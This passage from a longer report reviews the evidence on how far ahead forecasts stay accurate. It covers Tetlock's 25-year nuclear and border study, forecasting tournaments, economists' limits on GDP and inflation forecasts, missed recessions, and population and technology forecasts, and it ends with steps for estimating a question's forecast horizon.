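Experts were no more accurate than everyone else on border questions. Their average error was 0.097, compared with 0.092 for everyone else, a gap that chance could easily produce. Error grew by 0.005 with each additional year of forecast horizon on border questions, compared with 0.002 on nuclear questions.

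### Lost skill or rising base rates

Those growth rates reflect both lost skill and rising base rates because, as in the drought example, every question was about whether something would happen *within* 5, 10 or 25 years. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule separates the two effects. The rule is a demanding baseline here because nobody in 1988 or 1997 knew how many of the events would happen.

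The table below gives skill scores against that rule, to the nearest 5%. They are worked out from the averages and spreads of the forecasts in the paper's tables, because the paper does not calculate them.

| Topic and horizon | Events that happened | Brier score: base-rate rule | Brier score: non-experts | Brier score: experts | Skill: non-experts | Skill: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
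| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | too few events | too few events |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 40% | 65% |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 20% | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 35% | 30% |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 35% | 30% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 15% | 15% |

The base-rate rule's error grew by about 0.004 a year on both topics. Compared with the rule's error, the forecasters' error grew half as fast on nuclear questions and slightly faster on border questions.

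On border questions, skill held steady between 5 and 10 years and then fell by more than half. If the non-experts had kept their five-year skill, their error at 25 years would have been about 0.11 instead of 0.15. More than half of the increase from 0.06 therefore came from the higher base rate and the rest from lost skill. On nuclear questions, the base rate hardly changed between 10 and 25 years, so most of the extra error came from lost skill. At 25 years, the experts' error was still about half the rule's.

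The nuclear experts were better at long range at distinguishing countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The gap between the average probabilities they gave the two groups was 55 percentage points at 5 years, 58 at 10 and 63 at 25. This is probably because mistakes about timing matter less over a long window. In 1997 it was easier to see that North Korea might well test a weapon within 25 years than to say when. The water utility's managers could be in the same position, fairly sure that the pricing reform will pay for itself eventually but not that it will do so within eight years.

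The gap was smaller for forecasts about borders, and it narrowed at the longest horizon. For non-experts, it was 33 points at 5 years, 39 at 10 years and 27 at 25 years.

### How far to trust the 25-year result

The paper lists most of the study's faults, including that it was small and opportunistic, because few people in 1988 or 1997 expected to find any skill at 25 years. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They answered on a scale of 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to write zero if they thought the true chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero, and the data don't show whether a forecaster thought an event almost impossible or gave it a 4% chance. This matters little for Brier scores but a lot for logarithmic scores, which penalize confident mistakes much more heavily.

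The small number of events limits the evidence even more than the small number of people. Three countries produced all five nuclear successes, and Pakistan's tests were a direct response to India's. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, forecast year and horizon as independent evidence, although the same country can appear six times. The experts' lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of less than 0.001 suggests.

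The researchers checked whether a few disputed outcomes decided the result. They rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, the only alternative history they considered reasonably plausible, and the experts' lead grew slightly. They also rescored them for an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya followed Iran. Everyone's scores got much worse, but the experts stayed ahead.

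Nuclear war would have changed the ranking, however. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the experts scored better. If one had been used by 2007, the experts' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A forecaster who dismisses a rare disaster will score well until it happens, so a good record is weak evidence of how well someone judges the dangerous step in a plan.

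Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it. On that curve, border forecasters reach 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after 50 years, while nuclear experts stay well below it for a century. But 0.25 is the wrong baseline for rare events. At 25 years, the border forecasters scored 0.15 and the base-rate rule scored 0.17, so the forecasters would probably do worse than that rule long before the curve reached 0.25. The curve is also a weak guide to longer horizons because it was fitted to only three.

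Some of the lesser findings are more useful for making long forecasts. People raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. Someone who gives a border a 10% chance of changing in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay constant, should give it a 41% chance over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most forecasters whose five-year probability was 10% or more gave a 25-year probability lower than this formula implies, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, and the average was more accurate than most of the contributors.

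### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next project had far more money and much shorter horizons. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group estimated probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about world politics. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. It trained its forecasters, put some in groups, identified the most accurate as "superforecasters", and combined everyone's answers with an algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records.

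The questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournament generally looked more than a month but less than a year ahead, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019). The organisers also preferred questions that could reasonably be given a probability between 10% and 90%. Open Philanthropy reports that most forecasts had horizons of one to six months, so the tournament provides almost no direct evidence about longer horizons.

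A chart from the team's unpublished final report, reproduced by Muehlhauser, gives some evidence about accuracy over a year. It plots AUC against the time left before a question closed. AUC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were at roughly 0.5. Superforecasters were well above that, and they did about as well at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right.

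Muehlhauser suggests that if this pattern continued, superforecasters' accuracy would fall only slowly over longer horizons. He offers this as a possibility, and the chart doesn't support a stronger claim because few questions stayed open for over a year, and those that did may have differed from the rest. Such differences also distorted the long-range scores on the forecasting websites.

The choice of questions probably explains why ordinary forecasters in the tournament had no skill a year ahead, while generalists in the 25-year study beat the base rate on nuclear weapons ten years ahead. The tournament left out events that nearly everyone thought certain or impossible, but the 25-year study included many of them. Ranking Pakistan above Sweden as a likely nuclear power takes some knowledge, and a forecaster gets credit for it every time. Much of that easy credit disappears on questions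 with real doubt on both sides, which are the kind an evaluator usually faces when comparing two plausible plans.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used data from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA launched in 2017. Among questions that ran for at least 12 weeks, average accuracy improved steadily over the last 12 weeks in both seasons of the competition. They attribute this to new information arriving and to events ruling out possible answers, as when teams drop out of a baseball championship. Eliminations help even a forecaster who has learned nothing about the remaining teams.

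A forecaster estimating the chance that a ruler will fall by a certain date should lower it as the date approaches and the ruler remains in power. Tetlock recalls that his team's algorithm sometimes lowered the probability too fast and scored very badly when something happened at the last minute.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, tried applying these methods to much longer horizons. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. For four months they made forecasts, some reaching to 2100, and tried to persuade one another. Their answers became final on 31 October 2022.

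Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, so the scores cover only horizons of less than three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

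The individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. Tetlock's experts had lost to similar rules two decades earlier, but the superforecasters had proven records and months to argue about their answers.

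The forecasters were most wrong about AI. They predicted how well language models would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems, on MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, and on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

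On green technology they erred in the other direction, expecting too much progress. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. No single correction, such as always expecting more change, would have fixed these forecasts, because forecasters would have had to know which field was about to speed up.

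The institute had also hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose views about the distant future to trust, but it did not. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so the accurate participants did not hold distinctive opinions about those risks. Whether they are also better at long range is still unknown, because nobody can yet score the long-range forecasts. The 25-year study had a similar result. Its nuclear experts had the better record at 10 and 25 years, but they gave nuclear war within a century a 40% chance on average, and the others gave it 42%.

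### What sceptics and moderates can claim

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought on long-range forecasting. Sceptics hold that tiny disturbances nobody can detect in time can change the course of history, so any long-range success is luck. Moderates, whom the paper calls meliorists, think that some parts of the world settle back after a disturbance, and that people with the right knowledge can forecast those parts even at long range.

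Sceptics of the 25-year study mainly object that it used easy questions from a calm period. Anyone who read a newspaper in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil as future nuclear powers. According to the study, the experts still beat the generalists when only hard cases count, under several definitions of "hard". The narrowest definition covers only the three countries that did go nuclear, which is a poor test because a forecaster who gave every country a high probability would do well on it. The wider definitions, which add Iran and then Iraq, Syria and Libya, are more convincing because those countries never got the bomb, so the experts also had to avoid false alarms.

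Tetlock and colleagues concede the rest of the objection. Border experts had the same advantages as nuclear experts, except a well-understood subject, and those advantages did not help them. The researchers suggest that the scientific principles behind building a bomb are much better defined than those behind a secession, but they cannot test this with only two topics.

The moderates are right that the nuclear forecasts are evidence against the claim that skill at 25 years is impossible, and nothing in Tetlock's work shows a sudden drop in accuracy at five years. For judging an AI system's plan, however, the sceptics' evidence deserves more weight. Simple rules repeatedly beat individual experts and superforecasters, and ordinary forecasters showed no skill a year ahead on questions with real doubt. Expertise improved long-range forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and an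 evaluator cannot tell in advance which of the two a plan's subject more closely resembles. All these studies also tested forecasts of what would happen in the world as a whole, not of what a particular plan would change.

Tetlock and colleagues think sceptics and moderates will go on explaining away each other's evidence unless they bet on results in advance. They suggest, as an illustration, that sceptics might expect experts' advantage beyond five years to have an effect size of zero, give or take 0.1, while moderates might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The effect size is the average advantage divided by how much it varies between questions. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.40, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' guess and 1.3 from the moderates'. Tetlock and colleagues chose those guesses after seeing the result, so the comparison proves little. The next questions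 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament come due in 2030, so both sides still have time to bet on them.

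## The record of economic forecasts

Economists forecast the same few quantities on a fixed schedule, while political forecasters rarely face the same question twice. Every month the survey company Consensus Economics collects growth and inflation forecasts from banks and research institutes in dozens of countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors the world economy, publishes its own forecasts every April and October. Statistics offices later publish the actual figures and then revise them, so analysts have to choose which version to score against. Because the same quantity is forecast at several horizons, analysts can compare those forecasts without worrying that the long-range questions covered easier topics.

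### Two tests of the content horizon

The two main quantities forecast are inflation, the rise in consumer prices, and growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. For both, the content horizon is the furthest ahead that forecasts are more accurate than predicting the historical average.

In 2014, economists at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, calculated the ratio of mean squared error to variance at several horizons and found that forecasts two years ahead had larger errors than predicting the average would have. But a few dozen quarters are a small sample, and chance can push the ratio above or below 1. *How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) presents two statistical tests that account for this.

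For each forecast, the variance test takes the squared error and subtracts the squared distance between the outcome and the average outcome. It adds up the results and divides the total by an estimate of how much the outcomes vary, allowing for runs of good or bad quarters. Because the average is calculated from the same outcomes, it fits them slightly better than the true long-run average would. A forecaster who knew only the true long-run average would therefore tend to get a statistic a little above zero, and would get one below 0.0039 only 5% of the time. Breitung and Knüppel count forecasts as informative when the statistic is below 0.0039, which in practice means that the mean squared error is no larger than the variance of the outcomes.

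For the correlation test, the analyst fits a straight line, outcome = a + b × forecast, and checks whether b is reliably above zero. Forecasts can pass this test while failing the other. Suppose someone forecasts growth of 3%, 5% and 4% for three years, and the economy actually grows by 1%, 3% and 2%. Her mean squared error is 4, while the variance of actual growth is only 0.67, so forecasting the average every year would have been much more accurate. But she ranked the years correctly, and subtracting two percentage points from each forecast would have made all three exactly right.

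Breitung and Knüppel also ran both tests on simulated data. With 50 forecasts to score and 200 earlier observations to fit the forecasting model, the variance test passed useless forecasts about 11% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The more cautious correlation test passed them about 2% of the time.

Breitung and Knüppel then applied the tests to the average forecast of the Consensus Economics panel for the euro area and the G7 countries. Most of the data covered the 79 quarters from the third quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2016. The panel answers in the last month of a quarter, so a horizon of 0 means a quarter that is nearly over. Breitung and Knüppel tested that horizon first, then each longer horizon up to six quarters. They stopped at the first horizon where the forecasts failed and took the previous one as the limit.

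The table shows the median limit in quarters, with the range across countries in brackets. A limit of −1 means forecasters could not beat the average even for the current quarter.

| Quantity | Variance test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth on the previous quarter | 1.5 (1 to 3) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Inflation over the past year | 3 (2 to 5) | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Growth in household spending on the previous quarter | 0.5 (−1 to 3) | 3 (0 to 5) |
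| Quarterly change in the three-month interest rate | 2 (0 to 3) | 2 (0 to 6) |

Professional forecasters can predict GDP growth with some accuracy roughly half a year ahead. The gap between the tests is largest for household spending, probably because those forecasts tend to be biased, which the correlation test doesn't measure.

Sales-tax rises were an exception to these short limits, because governments announce large changes well in advance and prices jump on the day they take effect. Breitung and Knüppel left out the periods around such changes in Japan and the United Kingdom. When they put them back, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative up to six quarters ahead, the longest horizon they tested, and so were forecasts of household spending in both countries.

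In 2016 the panel's longer-range forecasts of American inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the whole period, so the panel seems to know the limits of its forecasting.

### What the tests can miss

Breitung and Knüppel warn that their tests may underestimate how far ahead forecasts contain information when that information is slight or when there are few forecasts to score. They simulated an economy based on American growth, in which 42% of any departure from the average carries over into the next quarter. Growth in this economy is slightly predictable at every horizon, but a perfect model could explain only 18% of the variation one quarter ahead, 3% two quarters ahead and 0.5% three quarters ahead. With 50 or 100 quarters of data, both tests most often put the limit at one quarter, and they correctly found information at all four horizons tested in no more than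 3% of runs. So a limit of two quarters means that any ability to forecast further ahead is too small to detect in twenty years of data, and probably too small to matter much.

Breitung and Knüppel also point out that a limit applies only to the forecasters studied, because people who used more information might be able to forecast further ahead. The published version of their paper, *How far can we forecast?* (2021), adds a comparison with the average of the data available when each forecast was made, which removes the advantage of hindsight. It still concludes that the forecasts are "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead".

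### Why annual figures look more predictable

The table's GDP and inflation rows measure change over different periods, so the better results for inflation don't necessarily mean that it is easier to forecast than growth. The GDP figures compare each quarter with the one before, while the inflation figures compare it with the same quarter a year earlier. Each inflation figure is therefore roughly the sum of four quarterly rates.

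Annual inflation combines four quarterly rates, and someone forecasting it two quarters ahead already knows the first. Suppose quarterly rates vary independently around a steady average. If she uses the known rate and the average for the other three, her mean squared error is three-quarters of the variance of annual inflation. She passes both tests without predicting how any of those three rates will differ from the average. One quarter ahead, she knows two of the four rates, and her error falls to half the variance. Three quarters ahead, all four rates are for the current quarter or later, but she usually has price data for the first month or so of the current quarter.

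Anyone could therefore reach a limit of about three quarters for annual inflation by arithmetic. *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018), a short version for non-specialists, concludes that the panel's forecasts of quarterly inflation are probably informative only for the current quarter. If so, GDP growth may be slightly easier to forecast than inflation.

Forecasts for calendar years have the same problem. The usual inflation figure for 2018 compares average prices in 2018 with average prices in 2017, so it depends on price changes as far back as the second quarter of 2017. At the end of 2015, a forecaster who knew something about that quarter alone could claim some knowledge of 2018. But even that quarter was six quarters away, beyond the forecasting limit in nearly every country. Anyone scoring forecasts needs to check how much of the predicted change had already happened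 when each forecast was made.

### When the average itself moves

An earlier study, Galbraith and Tkacz's *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* (2007), seemed to show that forecasters could predict inflation years ahead. Using American and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, they forecast each series from its own recent values, from a few common factors extracted from as many as 229 other series, or from a combination of the two. They fitted the models on the first half of the data, forecast the second half, and reported the best result at each horizon.

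For American GDP growth, the best method cut the squared error by at least 5% one quarter ahead and at least 2% two quarters ahead, but by less than 10% at every horizon. For inflation, the best method still cut the error by more than 10% after 36 months, the longest horizon tested. Trade balances and government deficits, measured as shares of GDP, also stayed predictable for years, mostly because they change slowly.

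Galbraith and Tkacz doubt their own result for inflation. Suppose inflation runs at about 7% for one decade and about 3% for the next. The average over both decades, 5%, is two points off in almost every year, so a forecaster who always predicts the current rate will beat it at nearly any horizon, even though she will miss the one change that matters, the drop to 3%. American inflation fell a long way after the 1970s, which probably explains much of the gap between the 36-month horizon in their data and the three-quarter horizon in the later data, from a period when inflation stayed close to 2%.

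A town that uses its average past water demand as a baseline has the same problem if a factory closed halfway through the record. Almost any forecast will look skilful against an outdated baseline.

### Recessions a year ahead

Growth is close to average in most quarters, so a forecaster can have small errors overall and still miss the years people most want to know about. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared forecasts of annual GDP growth with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases (12%).

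In April of the year before the one being forecast, the Consensus Economics average predicted a fall in output in 13 cases, and output fell in five of them. It missed the other 148 of the 153 recessions. Its April forecasts were right about whether output would fall in 88.1% of cases, while never predicting a recession would have been right in 88.3%. By October of the recession year, the panel had recognised 118 of the 153.

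The IMF's record was almost the same. An and colleagues report its errors at four horizons in the years when output fell.

| IMF forecast made in | Months left, including the current one | Recessions missed, out of 153 | Average overestimate of growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 21 | 147 | 5.9 |
| October of the year before | 15 | 136 | 5.2 |
| April of the recession year | 9 | 72 | 1.9 |
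| October of the recession year | 3 | 40 | 0.5 |

These overestimates partly result from how An and colleagues picked the years. If years are selected because growth was terrible, earlier forecasts for them will be too high, even if the forecasters used everything they could have known. A growth forecast is also a poor warning of risk. An economist who sees a 30% chance of −3% growth and a 70% chance of 3% growth should forecast 1.2%, which counts as a missed recession if output falls. Asking her for the probability of a recession would have shown whether she saw the danger.

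The comparison with ordinary years is better evidence. Early in the year before a recession, forecasts were almost the same as for any other year. They began to fall only around the middle of that year, and then in a series of small steps. A forecaster who used new information fully would be as likely to revise up as down after a cut, so a predictable run of cuts means she is reacting too slowly. Booms gave a similar result. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 points below actual growth.

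An and colleagues suggest that forecasters may miss recessions because they lack good data and models, or because they fear that a false alarm would do them more harm than a miss. They lean towards lack of information, partly because forecasters also miss booms. Their results changed little when they left out recessions that followed a currency or debt crisis.

The findings hold in other periods. The San Francisco Fed's *Predicting When the Economy Will Turn* covers 72 earlier recession years. In April of the year before each one, the panel expected growth in all but two cases, Russia and Ukraine in 1996. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, reports that the panel predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by the end of the preceding year. In September 2009, after the scale of the crisis had become clear, forecasters expected eight countries to be in recession the next year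 and were right about three.

### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation rose sharply in many countries from 2021, and the Bank of England's forecasting errors led it to commission a review by Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. He recommended that the bank's staff identify and explain their errors. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is the first they have published in response. It evaluates forecasts of inflation, growth, wages and other variables, over both the long term and recent years. According to Eastern Eye's *Bank of England admits years of 'repeatedly wrong' inflation forecasts*, the bank's inflation forecasts had been too low by nearly two percentage points since mid-2021, and its wage forecasts by almost three.

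*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) includes a formal evaluation of the bank's inflation forecasts, which were still accurate compared with common benchmarks despite the recent errors. Forecasts with large errors can still compare well because the simple rules used as benchmarks also miss sudden surges. The comparison measures whether the bank improved on those rules, but not whether its forecasts were good enough for the decisions that depended on them. A two-point miss is large for a bank that aims for inflation of 2%.

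In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that unpredictable shocks caused some of the bank's errors but that the bank also reacted too slowly. Its forecasts for the next period kept missing in the same direction, by growing amounts. If forecasts come in half a point too low, then one point, then one and a half, the errors follow a trend, which a forecaster can use to correct her next forecast. The water utility's managers could make the same check each year on the pricing reform. It would not help them foresee the shock, but it would stop them repeating the same mistake for three years.

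### What the average is still good for

Economists call a forecast "uninformative" when it does no better than predicting the average, but the average can still be useful. Galbraith and Tkacz compare this with the weather. Forecasters rarely publish daily temperatures more than a week ahead, but the usual temperature for a date next year is enough to decide whether to pack a coat. Similarly, a finance ministry can use average growth to plan its pensions, though that won't help it decide whether to cut taxes next spring in case of a recession.

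The distinction matters even more for the level of a country's income decades ahead. Suppose income grows by 2% a year on average and typically lands two points above or below that, with each year independent of the last. Forecasts of a single year's growth are then uninformative, but over 25 years the good and bad years partly cancel. Total growth, measured in logarithms, should be about 25 × 2 = 50 points, with a typical error of 2 × √25 = 10 points. The forecast is therefore that income will reach about 1.65 times its starting level, with about a two-in-three chance of landing between 1.5 and 1.8 times. Its squared error in logarithms is about one twenty-sixth of the error from assuming no growth.

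This forecaster has only extended a trend line, so her forecast depends on knowing the average growth rate. If the true average turns out to be 1% or 3%, total growth will be 25 points off, and income will be about 1.3 or 2.1 times its starting level instead of 1.65. The total error from yearly surprises grows only with the square root of time, while the error from a wrong average grows in proportion to time. A long-range forecast of income therefore depends mostly on past average growth continuing. The record of quarterly forecasts provides little evidence about whether it will, because it measures how well people predict departures from the average.

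Scores for forecasts of levels can also mislead, because the historical average is a poor baseline for a growing economy. Breitung and Knüppel note that skill measured against this average approaches a perfect score for a growing series, whatever the forecaster knows, so they apply their tests to changes.

### Why institutions publish three-year projections

Many forecasters publish figures well past these limits. Galbraith and Tkacz looked at about 80 published studies and found forecasts of American GDP as far as 40 quarters ahead. The typical study of GDP went up to eight quarters ahead, although Galbraith and Tkacz put the limit at two at most. Since 2016, staff at the European Central Bank and the euro area's national central banks have made projections up to three years ahead. In June 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog, the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected American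 growth of 2.2% in 2026, 2.3% in 2027 and 2.2% in 2028. A forecaster who expected the economy to stay near its average, and had no idea when it would depart from it, would publish figures this flat.

Breitung and Knüppel still think that projections of growth or inflation three calendar years ahead can make sense, although their own results suggest that nobody can forecast either that far ahead. Their sample may have been too small to find weak long-range information, and their tests assume that the average never changes. A forecaster who correctly judged that inflation was moving to a new level would have useful information several years ahead. Galbraith and Tkacz add that people may need a number for a distant year, however uncertain it is. They suggest that forecasters then say how little information the number contains and point readers to the average.

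Breitung and Knüppel think readers should treat the later years of the euro-area projections as scenarios that show how parts of the economy affect one another, rather than as predictions, mainly because the projections rest on assumptions about future interest rates. A central bank whose projection shows inflation at 4% in two years will probably raise interest rates to prevent it. If inflation then comes in at 2%, the projection was two points wrong but may have been right about what would have happened without the rise. Past errors at long horizons therefore combine the bank's mistakes about the economy with the effects of its own decisions.

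## Estimating how far ahead a question can be forecast

Professional forecasters can predict economic growth about half a year ahead, while a small group of nuclear specialists beat the base rate over 25 years. An evaluator needs to know whether a plan's questions are more like the growth forecasts or the nuclear ones. No formula can determine this, but five steps give a rough answer.

1. Write each question so that a stranger could settle it later, with a quantity, a date and the source that will give the answer.
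2. Find old forecasts of the same kind of quantity, made at several horizons for places or projects of similar size.
3. At each horizon, compare the errors in those forecasts with the errors of the simplest sensible rule. Skill runs out where the rule catches up.
4. If the old forecasts stop short of the horizon that matters, work out what caused their errors and how those causes would act over a longer time.
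5. Past the point where skill runs out, use the simple rule, and give a range as wide as the rule's past errors.

The second step usually produces only a loose match. In his 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser compared the questions in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* with the forecasts his colleagues make about grants. Tetlock chose precise questions with ready-made answers and usable base rates. The grant-makers write their questions quickly, often too vaguely to score, and rarely have a base rate. Muehlhauser thought this pointed to lower accuracy than Tetlock's experts achieved, although his colleagues could learn from Tetlock's results and many had some training in calibration. People who judge AI plans are probably in the grant-makers' position, so they should expect to be somewhat less accurate than the forecasters whose records they use.

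### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Weather forecasts fail so soon because the atmosphere magnifies small errors. Forecasters start from slightly wrong measurements, and each day's errors feed into the next day's. Suppose a temperature forecast starts out wrong by 0.25°C and the error doubles every two days. After eight days it is wrong by 4°C, and the usual temperature for the date is probably as good a guess. Halving the starting error with better instruments would delay that point by only two days. When errors grow like this, spending more on information extends the forecast horizon very little.

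Shocks can also accumulate without being magnified. Suppose the price a utility pays for electricity moves up or down by about 10% a year, and each move is permanent and independent of the last. Statisticians call this a random walk. The variances of independent moves add up, so the typical error after h years is 10% × √h, or 20% after four years and 30% after nine. Today's price is the best forecast at every horizon, so a forecaster who predicts "no change" loses no skill as her errors grow.

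Sometimes the system being forecast changes, and relationships that held for decades stop holding. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) reviewed old United Nations and World Bank population projections and found that 20-year projections for sub-Saharan Africa had put life expectancy almost five years too high. The council thinks that AIDS, poor economic growth and slow improvement in health services may have kept death rates from falling as fast as forecasters expected. Such errors can stay small for years and then jump, so a series of accurate short-range forecasts is weak evidence that long-range ones will be accurate.

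People also react to forecasts and plans. If the utility announces that the town will run short of water in August, households may water their gardens less, and the shortage may never come. The forecast then looks wrong although it was useful. The same happens when a central bank projects inflation and then acts to prevent it. Computer scientists call this performative prediction, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, defines to include any task in which predictions influence the distribution of outcomes. Plans can also provoke reactions, such as residents drilling their own wells to avoid a new water charge. If nobody acted on the old forecasts, their errors are a poor guide to the accuracy of a forecast that people will act on.

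### What keeps a question predictable

Slow change is the most dependable aid to forecasting far ahead. Populations turn over slowly, and the World Bank's 1998 projections implied that about half the people then alive would still be alive in 2050. Forecasts by age group show the effect most clearly. In projections up to 15 years ahead, demographers forecast the number of people aged 15 to 64 in each major world region to within about 2%, because all of those people had already been born. But for Europe and North America, the same projections overestimated the number of children under five by 12% and underestimated the number of people over 80 by 12%.

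Physical limits rule out some outcomes no matter how far ahead the forecast is. A town cannot lose more water through its pipes than it pumps into them, and households will not cut their use below what they need to drink, cook and wash. Schedules also help forecasters, as long as people keep to them. A utility that has signed a contract for 2,000 meters a year knows roughly how many it will have in three years, just as forecasters knew the dates of sales-tax rises in advance.

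Totals can also be forecast further ahead than their parts, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a related point in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They thought planners could usefully consider city layouts, demand for recreation or pollution rules much further ahead than international relations, because broad long-term trends are easier to project than sequences of unique events. Even so, they thought most studies looking more than five or ten years ahead were too uncertain to guide policy directly.

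### Population and energy

Population forecasts have the best long-range record. In 1958 the United Nations projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000, which was 3.6% above its 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion for that year. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that most of the UN's world projections since 1968 missed by 1% to 2%, and none by more than 5%. The National Research Council had put the error in the 1968 projection for 2000 at 7%. The UN also revises its estimates of past population, which may explain part of the disagreement. It changed its estimate for 1950 seventeen times between 1951 and 1996.

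Projections for single countries were much less accurate. The average error was a little under 5% five years ahead and grew by about 2.5 percentage points with every additional five years, reaching 17% at 30 years. If independent yearly surprises had caused all the error, it would have grown with the square root of time, to about 11% at 30 years. The faster growth suggests that demographers often got the trend itself wrong, which repeated the same mistake in each year of the projection. Fertility in several countries fell faster than they expected.

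In 20-year projections, the average error was 4% for countries with more than 100 million people and 19% for those with fewer than a million, partly because forecasters took less care over small countries. Unexpected migration added to the errors in the Middle East and North Africa, where 25-year projections were off by almost 25% on average.

None of these figures is compared with a simple forecasting rule, but one forecast quoted by Muehlhauser lets us make a rough comparison. The forecast, made in 1980, was that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. That was 5% too high by the 1998 estimate, while assuming no change since 1975 would have been 32% too low. A rule that continued the 1970s growth rate would be harder to beat, but this example doesn't test it.

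Forecasts of new energy technology have a far worse record than population forecasts, even at much shorter horizons. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture only about two years ahead. A population is large and changes slowly, while a young industry's output depends on a few projects that may never open. So "energy" is too broad a class for the second step, because a mature power grid may change slowly, as a population does.

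### What audits of old technology forecasts can teach

Kahn and Wiener's book also listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, relied on a 2002 audit by Richard Albright, who asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized", and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation for months or years.

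Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the items on the main list. This is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser looked for other evidence of their confidence. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list was more likely than that. If they gave each item 92% and 45 came true, their Brier score was about 0.47, almost twice as bad as always saying 50%. They also insisted that the book did not try to predict the future, which Muehlhauser accepts for its broad scenarios but not for the main list.

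A hit rate of 45% is still hard to interpret, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were. Muehlhauser ran into this problem throughout his 2019 review of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. One vague forecast from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check, such as a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The auditors found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15.

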